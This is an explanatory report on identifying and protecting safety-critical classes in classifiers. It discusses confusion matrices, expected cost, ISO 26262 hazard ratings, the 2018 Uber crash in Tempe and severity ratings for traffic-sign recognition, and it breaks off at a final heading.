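# Safety-critical classes in classification: how to identify them and how to protect them

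## Classes, confusions and unequal harm

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as an X-ray image, a radar echo or a camera frame, to one class from a fixed list. All classifiers make mistakes. When the label decides whether a vehicle brakes or a patient gets a biopsy, some mistakes can injure someone and others have no effect. A class is *safety-critical* if mistaking it for some other class, or some other class for it, can lead to injury through what the system then does. All other classes are *ordinary*.

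### Scores and labels

Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, describes a two-stage design that most classification systems share. The first stage computes a score for each class, which usually represents the probability that the input belongs to that class. The second stage turns the scores into a decision, most simply by picking the class with the highest score.

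A car that brakes by itself might use a front camera and a classifier that sorts each image into one of four classes: pedestrian, cyclist, car and background. Background means anything the car can safely ignore, such as a hedge or an empty stretch of road. At dusk, somebody in a dark coat steps off the kerb, and the classifier scores the image 0.45 for background, 0.38 for pedestrian, 0.10 for cyclist and 0.07 for car. It passes only the highest-scoring label, background, to the rest of the car, so the braking system never receives the 0.38 score for pedestrian.

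Elkan (2001) pointed out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that when some mistakes are worse than others, it can be best to act as if one class is true even though another is more probable. An engineer therefore doesn't have to choose the class with the highest score.

### Counting the confusions

To find out how often a classifier errs, engineers run it on test images whose true class they know and count the results in a *confusion matrix*. The table below shows invented counts for a classifier called camera A on 10,000 test images. Each row holds the images of one true class, and each column holds the images that received one label. (Some authors, including Elkan, put the predicted class in the rows, so it helps to check the layout of any published matrix.)

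| True class (camera A) | Label: pedestrian | Label: cyclist | Label: car | Label: background | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 120 | 20 | 5 | 55 | 200 | 60.0% |
| Cyclist | 10 | 80 | 4 | 6 | 100 | 80.0% |
| Car | 5 | 5 | 2,940 | 50 | 3,000 | 98.0% |
| Background | 15 | 5 | 40 | 6,640 | 6,700 | 99.1% |

The correct labels are on the diagonal and total 120 + 80 + 2,940 + 6,640 = 9,780, so accuracy, the share of all images labelled correctly, is 97.8%. Each cell off the diagonal counts a *confusion*, which is an ordered pair of the true class and the different class that the classifier predicts. Camera A labelled 55 pedestrians as background and 15 background images as pedestrians. The order matters because the first confusion is much more dangerous to people crossing the road.

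*Recall* is the share of a class's instances that the classifier labels correctly. Camera A's recall for pedestrians is 120 out of 200, or 60%. A *miss* is an instance of a safety-critical class that receives any other label, and a *false alarm* is an instance of another class that receives the safety-critical label. Camera A has 80 pedestrian misses (20 + 5 + 55) and 30 pedestrian false alarms (10 + 5 + 15).

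Mislabeling two of every five pedestrians is an awful result for a braking system, but the accuracy figure doesn't show it because pedestrians make up only 2% of the images. If camera A had missed all 200 of them, its accuracy would still have been 96.6%. Recall can also mislead on its own. A device that labels every image "pedestrian" has a pedestrian recall of 100% but raises 9,800 false alarms.

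Accuracy is still the usual measure in much of machine learning. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and record how they evaluated two-class classifiers. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences, with a share above 50%. At the third, which deals with health, the most common measure was how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones. The exact shares depend on the language model's reading of the papers, but the preference for accuracy outside medicine is probably too large to be explained by misreadings.

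### Putting a number on harm

The calculation accounts for harm using a *cost matrix*, a table that gives each confusion a number for the harm it does. The number can be an amount of money, but Elkan also mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. Ferrer advises setting the costs with experts in the task. The costs below, like the counts, are invented.

| True class | Label: pedestrian | Label: cyclist | Label: car | Label: background |
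|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Cyclist | 5 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Background | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Needless or badly timed braking has a cost of 1, while a case where the car fails to react to a person has a cost of 100. Confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist has a cost of 5, because the car still reacts to a person but may predict the wrong speed.

A list of *K* classes has *K*(*K* − 1) possible confusions, so the four classes here have twelve and a list of a hundred has 9,900. Agreeing on a separate cost for each confusion is impractical for a list that long. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) divides the classes into a sensitive and an insensitive group and uses only four costs. The highest applies when a sensitive class receives an insensitive label, as when a malignant tumour is labelled benign.

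The *expected cost* is the average cost per image. If $N_{ij}$ is the number of images of true class $i$ with label $j$, $c_{ij}$ the cost of that combination and $N$ the number of all images, then

$$EC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} c_{ij}\,N_{ij}$$

For camera A, the pedestrian row contributes 20 × 5 + 5 × 20 + 55 × 100 = 5,700. The cyclist row adds 730, the car row 1,010 and the background row 60, for a total of 7,500. Dividing by 10,000 images gives an expected cost of 0.75. The 55 pedestrians classified as background account for almost three quarters of this cost, but only a quarter of camera A's 220 errors.

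Camera B makes 220 errors as well, on the same images, but they fall elsewhere. These counts are also invented.

| True class (camera B) | Label: pedestrian | Label: cyclist | Label: car | Label: background | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 180 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 200 | 90.0% |
| Cyclist | 6 | 90 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 90.0% |
| Car | 10 | 10 | 2,910 | 70 | 3,000 | 97.0% |
| Background | 50 | 10 | 40 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 98.5% |

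Camera B's accuracy is also 97.8%. The four rows contribute 700, 350, 1,420 and 100, so its expected cost is 0.257, about a third of camera A's. Camera B misses 20 pedestrians, compared with camera A's 80, but it raises more false alarms (66 compared with 30) and labels more cars as background.

If every confusion had a cost of 1, both cameras would have an expected cost of 220 / 10,000 = 0.022, which is one minus their accuracy. Ferrer states that, in general, accuracy is equivalent to an expected cost in which all mistakes have the same cost. Balanced accuracy, a popular fix, averages the recalls of all classes. Ferrer shows that this also implies a cost matrix, in which mistakes have a higher cost the rarer their true class is. Under balanced accuracy, missing a cyclist would count twice as much as missing a pedestrian, only because the test set contains half as many cyclists. It seems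 better to write the costs down so that people can dispute them. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends expected cost for all classification tasks. In 2022, Ferrer knew of no field outside speech processing where using it was standard practice.

One weakness of expected cost is that it depends on how common each class is in the test, which may not match the road. Ferrer proposes keeping the error rates measured within each class but replacing the test's class frequencies with those engineers expect in use. Near a school, pedestrians might make up 4% of the images instead of 2%. If the share of background images shrinks to match, camera A's expected cost rises from 0.75 to 1.32, while its accuracy falls from 97.8% to 97.0%.

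Expected cost is also an average, so harmless successes can dilute the effect of serious errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) describes this problem in software that reads financial documents, where many correct but unimportant fields can offset one critical error in a weighted score. It proposes reporting critical errors separately and setting hard limits for acceptance. If the camera test included 90,000 more background images and the error rates stayed the same, camera A's expected cost would drop to about 0.08, but the camera would miss just as many pedestrians.

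Ferrer suggests comparing any classifier with the best system that gives the same answer for every input. Under the costs above, that system always answers "pedestrian", and its expected cost is 1.02. Camera A, despite its accuracy, removes only about a quarter of that cost, while camera B removes about three quarters. This may mean that camera A is a poor classifier, or that a cost of 1 is too low for needless braking, since a car that brakes at every image is useless. Only the ratios between the costs matter here because, as Elkan notes, multiplying every cost by the same positive number changes no optimal decision.

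### From a label to an injury

In an automated car, whether a label leads to injury depends on the software that uses it to predict where the object will go, the software that decides whether to brake, and the brakes themselves. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined a case in which this process failed in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman crossing a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona.

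The car's radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to Fortune (2019), the system first classified her as a vehicle and then changed its classification several times. Streetsblog (2019) lists the labels as vehicle, bicycle and unknown object; the system never classified her as a pedestrian. The investigators found that even though the system had detected her, it could not correctly predict her path as the labels changed. They also found that the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so a correct label alone might not have saved her.

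In safety engineering, a *hazard* is a "potential source of harm", as defined in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary (IEC, 2013). For a system that acts on a classifier's labels, the hazard is a state or behaviour of the whole system that can lead to injury, such as a car that does not slow down as it approaches a person on the road. A wrong label can cause that hazard, and so can worn brakes.

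An *integrity level* is a grade in a safety standard that sets how rigorously engineers must develop a function and how often it may fail dangerously. Industry and rail use safety integrity levels (SIL), while ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), from A, the least stringent, to D. The required level rises with the severity of the possible injury and with people's exposure to the hazard. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005) gives the example of a rotating blade that must stop when an operator lifts its cover. The required level is higher if the operator could lose a hand than if they would only be bruised, and higher if they lift the cover many times a day than if they lift it less than once a month.

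IEC counts everything the stop depends on, from the switch in the cover through the circuit to the motor and the brake, and says that nobody can determine safety without considering the whole system and its surroundings. A classifier, like that switch, is only one part of a system. Its confusion matrix records how often each confusion occurs, but the harm depends on what the system does with the label, so the same confusion may be deadly in one vehicle and trivial in another.

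Anyone who builds such a system therefore needs to work out which of its classes are safety-critical, why those classes should be treated differently when training and testing already cover every class, and how to treat them differently.

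## What makes a class safety-critical

The definition of a safety-critical class covers both missing the class and predicting it wrongly, and it takes into account what the system does with the label. Testing four simpler definitions on awkward cases shows why this one has so many parts.

### Four simpler definitions

Whether a class is safety-critical depends on the harm that errors involving it can cause in a particular system, so its name is an unreliable guide. Choosing classes that name something easily hurt, such as a pedestrian, or something that can hurt others, such as a lorry, works reasonably well for a car that brakes by itself, but the same classes can be harmless elsewhere. Rasch and Pai (2026), in *MicroVision*, published street images for training programs to find pedestrians, cyclists and e-scooter riders. They suggest using the images for traffic safety and for monitoring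 how people use bicycles and e-scooters. If a camera that only counts traffic labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, the city gets a slightly wrong total and nobody gets hurt. A class with a harmless name can also be safety-critical. For example, if a train that watches the rails ahead applies the label "clear track" when a person is on the track, the error could kill them.

A better test is to ask what happens when the classifier misses a member of the class. By this test, pedestrians are critical for the braking car, which may hit a pedestrian it has labelled as background, but ordinary for the traffic counter. For the train, "person" is critical and "clear track" is ordinary, since mistaking a clear track for a person only stops the train. However, a landslide can also derail a train, and the class list may not include landslides. The classifier must still give the landslide a label from its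 list, and the accident happens if that label is "clear track". Guarding the listed classes against misses does not address this case. Engineers can address it by also treating "clear track" as critical and letting the classifier give that label only on strong evidence.

That suggests looking at inputs wrongly assigned to a class. The medical counterpart of the false "clear track" is the false "benign", which can send a patient with cancer home untreated. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) includes skin lesions among its test cases and treats benign versus malignant as the critical distinction. It also separates plausible errors that a person might make from "non-human" ones, which it describes as potentially dangerous. Whether an error looks human seems to me separate from whether it can injure someone. A melanoma that resembles a harmless mole might fool a dermatologist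 too, but missing it would be just as dangerous for the patient.

Measuring only the confusions into a class isn't enough either. Camera A, the worse of the two invented cameras, labelled 6,751 images as background, and 61 of them showed a pedestrian or cyclist. The test contained only 300 pedestrians and cyclists, so the camera labelled a fifth of them as background. An engineer who checked only how often the label "background" was correct would see an error rate of 0.9% and probably not notice the problem.

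The last alternative is to apply the word "critical" to individual confusions, and to call a class critical only because of the confusions it is involved in. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) grades each pair of true and predicted classes by severity, because the severity of an error depends on both. For example, reading a speed limit of 30 as 80 may cause a serious accident, while reading 80 as 30 mostly holds up traffic. I think this is nearly right, since harm starts from a particular confusion, but it leaves out the landslide, which has no class and so no cell in the confusion matrix. Many remedies also act on whole classes. Collecting more pictures of pedestrians, or requiring a higher score before the classifier answers "background", changes several confusions at once.

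This report defines safety-critical classes by the individual confusions that cause harm. Let $H$ be the set of these critical confusions, written as pairs $(i, j)$ of true class and predicted label. Class $k$ is safety-critical if it appears in either position of a pair in $H$. The table applies this definition to the examples so far.

| Class and system | Names something vulnerable or dangerous | Harmful confusion out of it | Harmful confusion into it | Safety-critical |
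|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, braking car | Yes | Yes | Only if needless braking can injure someone | Yes |
| Background, braking car | No | Only if needless braking can injure someone | Yes | Yes |
| Clear track, train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pedestrian, traffic counter | Yes | No | No | No |

This definition is broad. In the braking car, all four classes are critical, because failing to notice another car can also cause a crash. The label therefore doesn't help engineers set priorities, and they still need the list of pairs to know what to protect. They need to keep misses low for the pedestrian class and keep people out of the background class. These can be the same errors. For example, the 55 pedestrians that camera A labelled as background are misses for the pedestrian class and false alarms for the background class.

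### One landing, two tasks

The set $H$ can change while the classifier stays the same. Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, discuss an aircraft that uses a camera to land. A neural network finds the runway in the image, and other systems navigate by its position. During the approach, it is critical that the network doesn't mistake a highway for a runway, so it needs high *precision* for the runway class, meaning that a large share of what it labels as runways are runways. Briefly missing the real runway is less serious, provided the crew has time to break off and try again.

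Once the runway is in sight, the task may shift to finding debris or misplaced vehicles on it. Missing one could be catastrophic, so recall now matters most. Confusing two kinds of obstacle, such as a fire truck and a car, matters little because the aircraft must not land there in either case.

"Car" and "fire truck" are both safety-critical classes because labelling either as empty runway could be fatal, though confusing them with each other is harmless. An obstacle detector that needs no class label would be enough for this part of the landing. Forsberg and colleagues offer this as a design argument without measurements, and it needs none. They observe that good perception has no universal definition and depends on the system around it. Here it also depends on the stage of the flight.

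### The Tempe crash

The fatal 2018 crash in Tempe shows the same dependence in a real system. The woman who was killed was walking a bicycle across the road. Uber's software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other" (unknown). According to the NTSB, it then predicted the object's path from a goal associated with that label and from the object's earlier positions (its tracking history).

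The software normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane, and could assign a bicycle the same goal. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", treated it as standing still, and did not consider it a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history and began again. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's data.

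| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car |
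| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in an emergency, because the company feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the car could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph.

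Those limits were a deceleration of 7 m/s², building up at no more than 5 m/s³. By my calculation, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop within those limits, so it would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before reaching her. At that moment her label was "bicycle" and the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

The NTSB attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software might still have predicted such a person's crossing path from their observed speed if it had kept detecting them as a pedestrian, so a steady and correct label might have helped.

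"Pedestrian", "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" were all safety-critical classes in this system. The woman was a pedestrian, but the harm came through the labels she received instead. Under "other", the software treated her as a stationary object, and under "vehicle" and "bicycle", it treated her as traffic in the next lane. In the invented cost matrix for the braking car, labelling a pedestrian as a cyclist had a cost of only 5, because the car still reacted to a person. In Uber's car, the same confusion led the software to expect a person crossing the road to move along it.

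Each change of label also erased the tracking history that could have shown her moving steadily towards the car's lane. A confusion matrix built from separate images doesn't record that loss. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep the tracking history when a label changes, which made the same confusions less dangerous without making the classifier more accurate.

The test car also had a factory-fitted Volvo system that could brake for pedestrians, cyclists and large animals, but Uber's car switched it off whenever the automated driving system was running. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed, so the real result could have been worse. Still, confusing pedestrians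 with cyclists should matter much less for a system that brakes for both than it did for Uber's.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, so the labels were not the main cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

### Rare classes, difficult classes and nearby objects

Safety-critical classes aren't necessarily rare, though the examples people worry about often are. In the camera test, background was both safety-critical and by far the most common class. Rasch and Pai left mopeds and large cargo cycles out of their classes because they appeared too seldom and would have unbalanced the data. A moped rider is no better protected than a cyclist, so leaving mopeds out doesn't imply that they matter less for safety. Class imbalance makes some classes harder to learn, but it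 doesn't determine the consequences of a confusion.

How difficult a class is to label is also a poor guide to whether it is safety-critical. Rasch and Pai had three people label the same 258 images independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.94 for e-scooter riders and 0.92 for cyclists, but only 0.73 for parked e-scooters, the hardest class for these annotators. A parked e-scooter can be an obstacle, but it is usually worse for a car to overlook a rider. Models may have difficulty with different classes than people do, but their error rates don't measure harm either.

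A class can also be critical while most of its members are not, at any given moment. A cyclist about to cross in front of a car and another riding away 100 metres behind it have the same label, but only one of them is in danger if the car fails to notice them. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, propose a safety score that takes this into account. They give each object a criticality $C$ between 0 and 1, which reflects how necessary it is to perceive that object. For a vehicle on a collision course, it depends on the time to collision, $TTC$, in seconds:

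$$C_{TTC} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{3(TTC - 2.5)}}$$

The value for time to collision is 0.99 when one second remains, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four seconds. It covers only objects that are going to collide, so there are also values for near misses and for vehicles approaching from behind, and the score is the highest of the three.

Pedestrians and cyclists can change direction more suddenly, so each gets a circular zone with a radius equal to the distance they cover in four seconds. If the car is inside that circle, $C$ is 1. The radius is about five to six metres for someone walking and would be 20 metres for a cyclist riding at 5 m/s.

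Gamerdinger and colleagues multiply $C$ by a severity $I$ for the injury that a collision would cause. For people outside a vehicle, they use an existing statistical model of pedestrian accidents, in which the probability of death depends on the vehicle's speed $V$ and the person's age $A$:

$$P_{death} = \frac{e^{z}}{1 + e^{z}}, \qquad z = -8.0941 + 0.0012\,V^2 + 0.0525\,A$$

A collision at 50 km/h has about a 5% chance of killing a 40-year-old pedestrian and a 29% chance of killing an 80-year-old. A single severity value for the whole "pedestrian" class averages over such differences. The final score gives the worst object 16 times the weight of an ordinary one and the second worst four times, so many good detections can't cancel out one disastrous miss.

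In one simulated scenario, a car drives towards an intersection and fails to detect one vehicle, which is coming from the left and about to hit it. Over 28 frames, the safety score for objects falls from 0.74 to 0.04. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the car detects nearly everything else. The team chose this example and designed the simulated sensors so that they could create such errors. They report that the usual measures and the safety score agree in most scenarios. But the example shows that the two can disagree, and that a class-by-class count of misses wouldn't reveal this.

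Critical objects are difficult to identify, especially when they are pedestrians. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger et al., 2026) compared several existing rules on 5.5 million labelled objects from simulated traffic. A rule based on time to collision was almost always right when it marked a pedestrian as critical (precision 0.99), but it found only 3% of the critical pedestrians. Another rule, based on the time between the start of an evasive manoeuvre and the collision, found 97% of them, but more than 90% of its warnings were wrong.

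The team's own rule marks a pedestrian as critical if the car could reach any space the pedestrian could reach at a fast walk. It also marks any pedestrian on the road ahead within twice the car's braking distance. Its precision was 0.96 but its recall was only 0.45, so it missed more than half of the critical pedestrians. The paper reports an F1 of 0.57 for the rule, compared with 0.39 for the best earlier rule, although the rule's precision and recall give an F1 of 0.61. A learned random forest model reached an F1 of 0.94 across all kinds of road user, but the team chose its decision threshold on the test data, which inflates the result.

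These figures also depend on what "critical" means. According to the paper, there is no standard definition, so the team had to create the correct answers using its own rules. A recall of 0.45 might be alarming, or it might partly reflect rules that were too cautious.

I doubt that object criticality could replace safety-critical classes altogether. The 2025 score works offline, where the true type, position and speed of every object are known. A car on the road has to estimate them, and a wrong label can make the other estimates wrong too. Uber's software placed the woman in Tempe outside the car's path for most of the 5.6 seconds, largely because it misclassified her. Object criticality is more useful for deciding which misses of a safety-critical class to count most heavily.

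### What the class list can hide

All of these measures take the class list as given. But someone chose that list, and a test can only reveal a confusion between two things if the list puts them in separate classes.

Suppose the engineers of camera A merged pedestrians and cyclists into one class called "person". The 30 confusions between the two would no longer count as errors. Accuracy would rise from 97.8% to 98.1%, the expected cost would fall from 0.75 to 0.735, and recall for the new class would be 76.7%, well above the old 60% for pedestrians. The camera, however, would be no better than before. Merging the classes may be reasonable if the car brakes in the same way for both, just as a single class for obstacles might be enough on the runway. But if the system predicts different paths for pedestrians and cyclists, merging them removes a safety-critical distinction.

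Rasch and Pai made the MicroVision dataset partly because merged classes of this kind are common. They write that some image sets label pedestrians and the riders of small vehicles together as "person", and that others have no e-scooters at all. An e-scooter rider can look like a pedestrian from a distance but travel as fast as a cyclist, so MicroVision has separate classes for pedestrians, cyclists, e-scooter riders, parked bicycles and parked e-scooters. Its annotators label someone pushing a vehicle as two objects, a pedestrian and a vehicle. Under that rule, the woman in Tempe would have been labelled as a pedestrian next to a bicycle. Uber's software gave her one label at a time, including "bicycle", which was correct only for what she was pushing.

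Two datasets may use the same class name for different things. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) examines 78 datasets of traffic scenes. CityPersons separates pedestrians from riders and sitting people, while LLVIP puts pedestrians, riders, passengers and people squatting on the sidewalk into one class. A recall of 90% for "person" on one of these datasets is therefore not comparable with 90% on the other.

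Some of the labelling errors Huang and colleagues found concern the people a car most needs to notice. In EuroCity Persons, several people on a zebra crossing are labelled as a far-away group, although they are closer to the car than others on the sidewalk who are labelled as pedestrians. The same dataset labels a scooter rider as a pedestrian and leaves out the scooter. In Caltech, an older pedestrian dataset, a person standing in moving traffic has no label at all. Training on that image teaches a model to treat the person as background, and in a test, correctly detecting the person would count as a false alarm. Huang and colleagues show selected examples and give no overall error rate, so it isn't clear how much these errors affect a typical test result.

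A list of classes may also leave out some people. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (2025), a review of camera systems for protecting people in traffic, notes that wheelchair users have a low profile and are easy to confuse with small vehicles or static obstacles, and that systems often misclassify people with strollers, luggage or umbrellas. If wheelchair users have no class of their own, the confusion matrix has no row for them, and errors on them are either spread over other rows or absent from the test. The consequences again depend on the system. Software that ignores stationary objects outside its path, as Uber's did, could be very dangerous to a wheelchair user at the roadside if it classifies them as a static obstacle.

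Sometimes the safety-critical classes only become clear when you consider the position of the person at risk. In *Safety-oriented sidewalk and road segmentation for smartphone-based assistive navigation*, Calim, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026) worked on software that classifies every pixel of a phone camera image and might one day guide blind pedestrians. They worry most about road labelled as sidewalk, an error they call "false-safe" because it presents a dangerous area as a place to walk. Most street datasets show the view from a car, where sidewalks are often small, and even sidewalk datasets may omit or merge classes such as bicycles, people and traffic lights.

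The first author is blind, and his experience informed the team's choice of nine classes, including road, sidewalk, bike lane and obstacle. Kerbs have no class of their own, although the paper mentions them among the details that car datasets may lack.

The team compared models by mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted areas overlap with the true ones, averaged over the classes. The best model on that measure scored 0.715 and labelled road as sidewalk at a rate of 0.097. Another model scored 0.690 but had a lower error rate of 0.079. A third nearly matched the best score, with 0.714, and had an error rate of 0.084. The paper gives no spread for these error rates, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Nobody has tested whether fewer such errors make blind users safer.

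The opposite error, labelling sidewalk as road, might give these users an unnecessary warning, but it could lead a self-driving car that uses the same two classes to drive onto the sidewalk.

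## Finding the safety-critical classes of a task

Engineers have to identify the safety-critical classes for each system, because the consequences of confusing two classes depend on the system. They do this with a *hazard analysis*, a structured search for ways the system could injure someone. For road vehicles, the usual method comes from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard that defines integrity levels A to D. The standard doesn't mention neural networks, but engineers can apply its method to one confusion at a time.

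### Rating a confusion

Suppose the invented braking car has no human driver, and its engineers want to rate the confusion "pedestrian predicted as background".

They begin by listing every function that uses the label. In this car, those might be the emergency brake, the software that predicts where objects will move, and a screen that shows passengers what is around them.

For each function, the engineers write down what the car does after the confusion. The screen leaves out the pedestrian, which causes no injury. The prediction software computes no path for her and the brake stays off, so the car keeps its speed. This is dangerous only if she is in the car's way, not if she is waiting on the sidewalk, so the engineers must also describe a driving situation. Here, she steps into the lane on a city street while the car is travelling at 50 km/h.

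ISO 26262 rates this combination of behaviour and situation on three scales:

- *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- *Exposure* runs from E0 (a situation that practically never occurs) to E4 (one that takes up more than about a tenth of operating time).
- *Controllability* runs from C0 (anyone could avoid the harm) to C3 (fewer than nine in ten drivers or other people involved could).

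A collision at 50 km/h can kill a pedestrian, so severity is S3. City cars drive among pedestrians every day, which suggests an exposure of E4. Nobody in the car can take over and the pedestrian may have no time to jump back, so controllability is C3.

The standard has a table that turns the three ratings into an integrity level. If no rating is 0, the level depends only on the sum of the three digits. A sum of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For a sum of 6 or less, ordinary quality management is enough. This confusion has a sum of 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so it gets level D. The table below rates three more confusions for the same car. All the ratings are illustrative.

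| Confusion | What the car does | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian predicted as background | Drives on towards the person | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Car predicted as background | Drives on towards the other car | S2 | E4 | C3 | C |
| Pedestrian predicted as cyclist | Expects the wrong speed and may brake late | S2 | E3 | C3 | B |
| Background predicted as pedestrian | Brakes hard for nothing, and the car behind may hit it | S1 | E4 | C2 | A |

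The last step is to mark as safety-critical every confusion that can injure someone and every class that appears in one. Here, that includes all four classes. A confusion with a sum of 6 or less can still injure someone, so it is still critical by this report's definition. The term "safety-critical" doesn't rank confusions, so engineers use the levels to set priorities. If several functions use the same label, the highest level among them determines how strictly engineers must treat the confusion.

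These ratings depend heavily on how the engineers describe the situation. "A pedestrian steps out between parked vans at dusk" is much rarer than "a pedestrian crosses a city street" and might only get E2, which would lower the level from D to B. Splitting a situation into enough narrow descriptions could make any hazard look rare, so it's safer to rate the broad situation. The ratings also depend on whether a driver is watching the road. If one is, and the system only brakes as a backup, controllability might be C2 and the level C.

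Exposure measures how often the car is in the situation, not how often the classifier errs. The analysis assumes that the error happens. Camera A and camera B would therefore get the same level, even though they miss very different numbers of pedestrians. The level sets how strict the requirements are, and engineers then have to test whether either camera meets them.

### Errors without a fault

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. A classifier that labels a person in a dark coat as background may have no broken part or programming mistake, because its training produced that behaviour. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) summarises the standards that cover hazards like this. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise without a fault, including those caused by the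 limits of sensors and machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, which is specific to machine learning in vehicles, addresses weak robustness and poor generalisation, and recommends measures such as redundancy, robustness tests and additional training data.

A hazard analysis of confusions involves identifying the conditions under which each critical confusion becomes likely. For example, a classifier might very rarely mistake a pedestrian for background at noon but often do so at dusk, and an average over all test images would hide the difference.

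Pavlitska and colleagues also did their own analysis of camera systems in automated cars. They started from five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation, high computing demands, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. They named a hazard for each weakness and rated it according to ISO 26262. For example, failing to detect objects in unfamiliar conditions can lead to a fatal collision.

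They rated the controllability of false obstacles C2 because a driver might regain control, but rated misclassifications caused by an attacker C3 because highly automated cars have no driver to fall back on. These two ratings assume different vehicles. In a car without a driver, nobody could correct the reaction to a false obstacle either, so the difference between C2 and C3 is weak evidence of which error is worse.

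The paper describes its ratings as subjective and based on its authors' judgement, without incident data or a panel of experts. The ratings also cover weaknesses of networks in general, so an engineer who uses the analysis still has to go through the confusions between the task's classes.

Their second analysis covers deliberate attacks, which they rate by impact and feasibility. One example is a sticker on a vehicle that makes a network classify the scene as an empty road. They rate the impact as high and the feasibility as medium, since the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. An attacker can choose which confusion to cause, so a critical confusion belongs on the list even if it never occurs in ordinary tests.

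### Severity ratings for traffic signs

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, by a team at the University of Tsukuba, rates every possible confusion between classes in two sets of traffic sign images. GTSRB contains 43 classes of German signs, which gives 1,806 possible confusions, and ArTS contains Arabic signs.

The team used *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a method common in manufacturing and healthcare. Analysts list the ways a system can fail and rate each for its probability, its severity and the chance of detecting it before it does harm. The team listed eight failures of a sign recognition system, including a blocked camera, a slow computer and a cyberattack, but analysed only one in detail, which was assigning the wrong label to a sign. They left out the chance of detection because the system works in real time, so they calculated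 risk as probability times severity.

A confusion has severity level 0 if it poses no safety risk, such as reading "pedestrian crossing" as "school crossing". Level 1 covers minor effects that are unlikely to cause an accident, and level 2 covers confusions that may cause a serious one. The team gave the three levels scores of 0, 1 and 10. With these scores as costs, a system's risk is its expected cost, the average per image, and its safety score is

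$$\text{Safety} = \frac{1}{1+\text{Risk}}$$

Three levels make it practical to rate 1,806 confusions, but some ratings are hard to defend. In the German table, a stop sign read as "go right" has a rating of 0, yet the car might turn into a junction without stopping, which could easily cause a crash. A similar confusion in the Arabic table, a stop sign read as "front or right", has a rating of 1. In both tables, a stop sign read as a speed limit of 60 has a rating of 2, although the main danger is still that the car doesn't stop.

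The German table also gives a 2 both to misreading a 60 limit as 120 and to misreading a 120 limit as 60. The second rating makes sense if the car brakes sharply in fast traffic, but seems too high if it slows down gradually. The right rating depends on how the car responds to a new limit, so it can't be determined from the signs alone.

The probability estimate is also weak. The team measured probability as the share of all test images that fall into each confusion, so the risk, like any expected cost, depends on how common each sign is in the test set. That may differ from how common the sign is on the road. The share also stands in for exposure in ISO 26262, which would account for how often another car is crossing the junction at a stop sign, but a photograph of the sign doesn't show that.

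### Voting and the weight of a severe error

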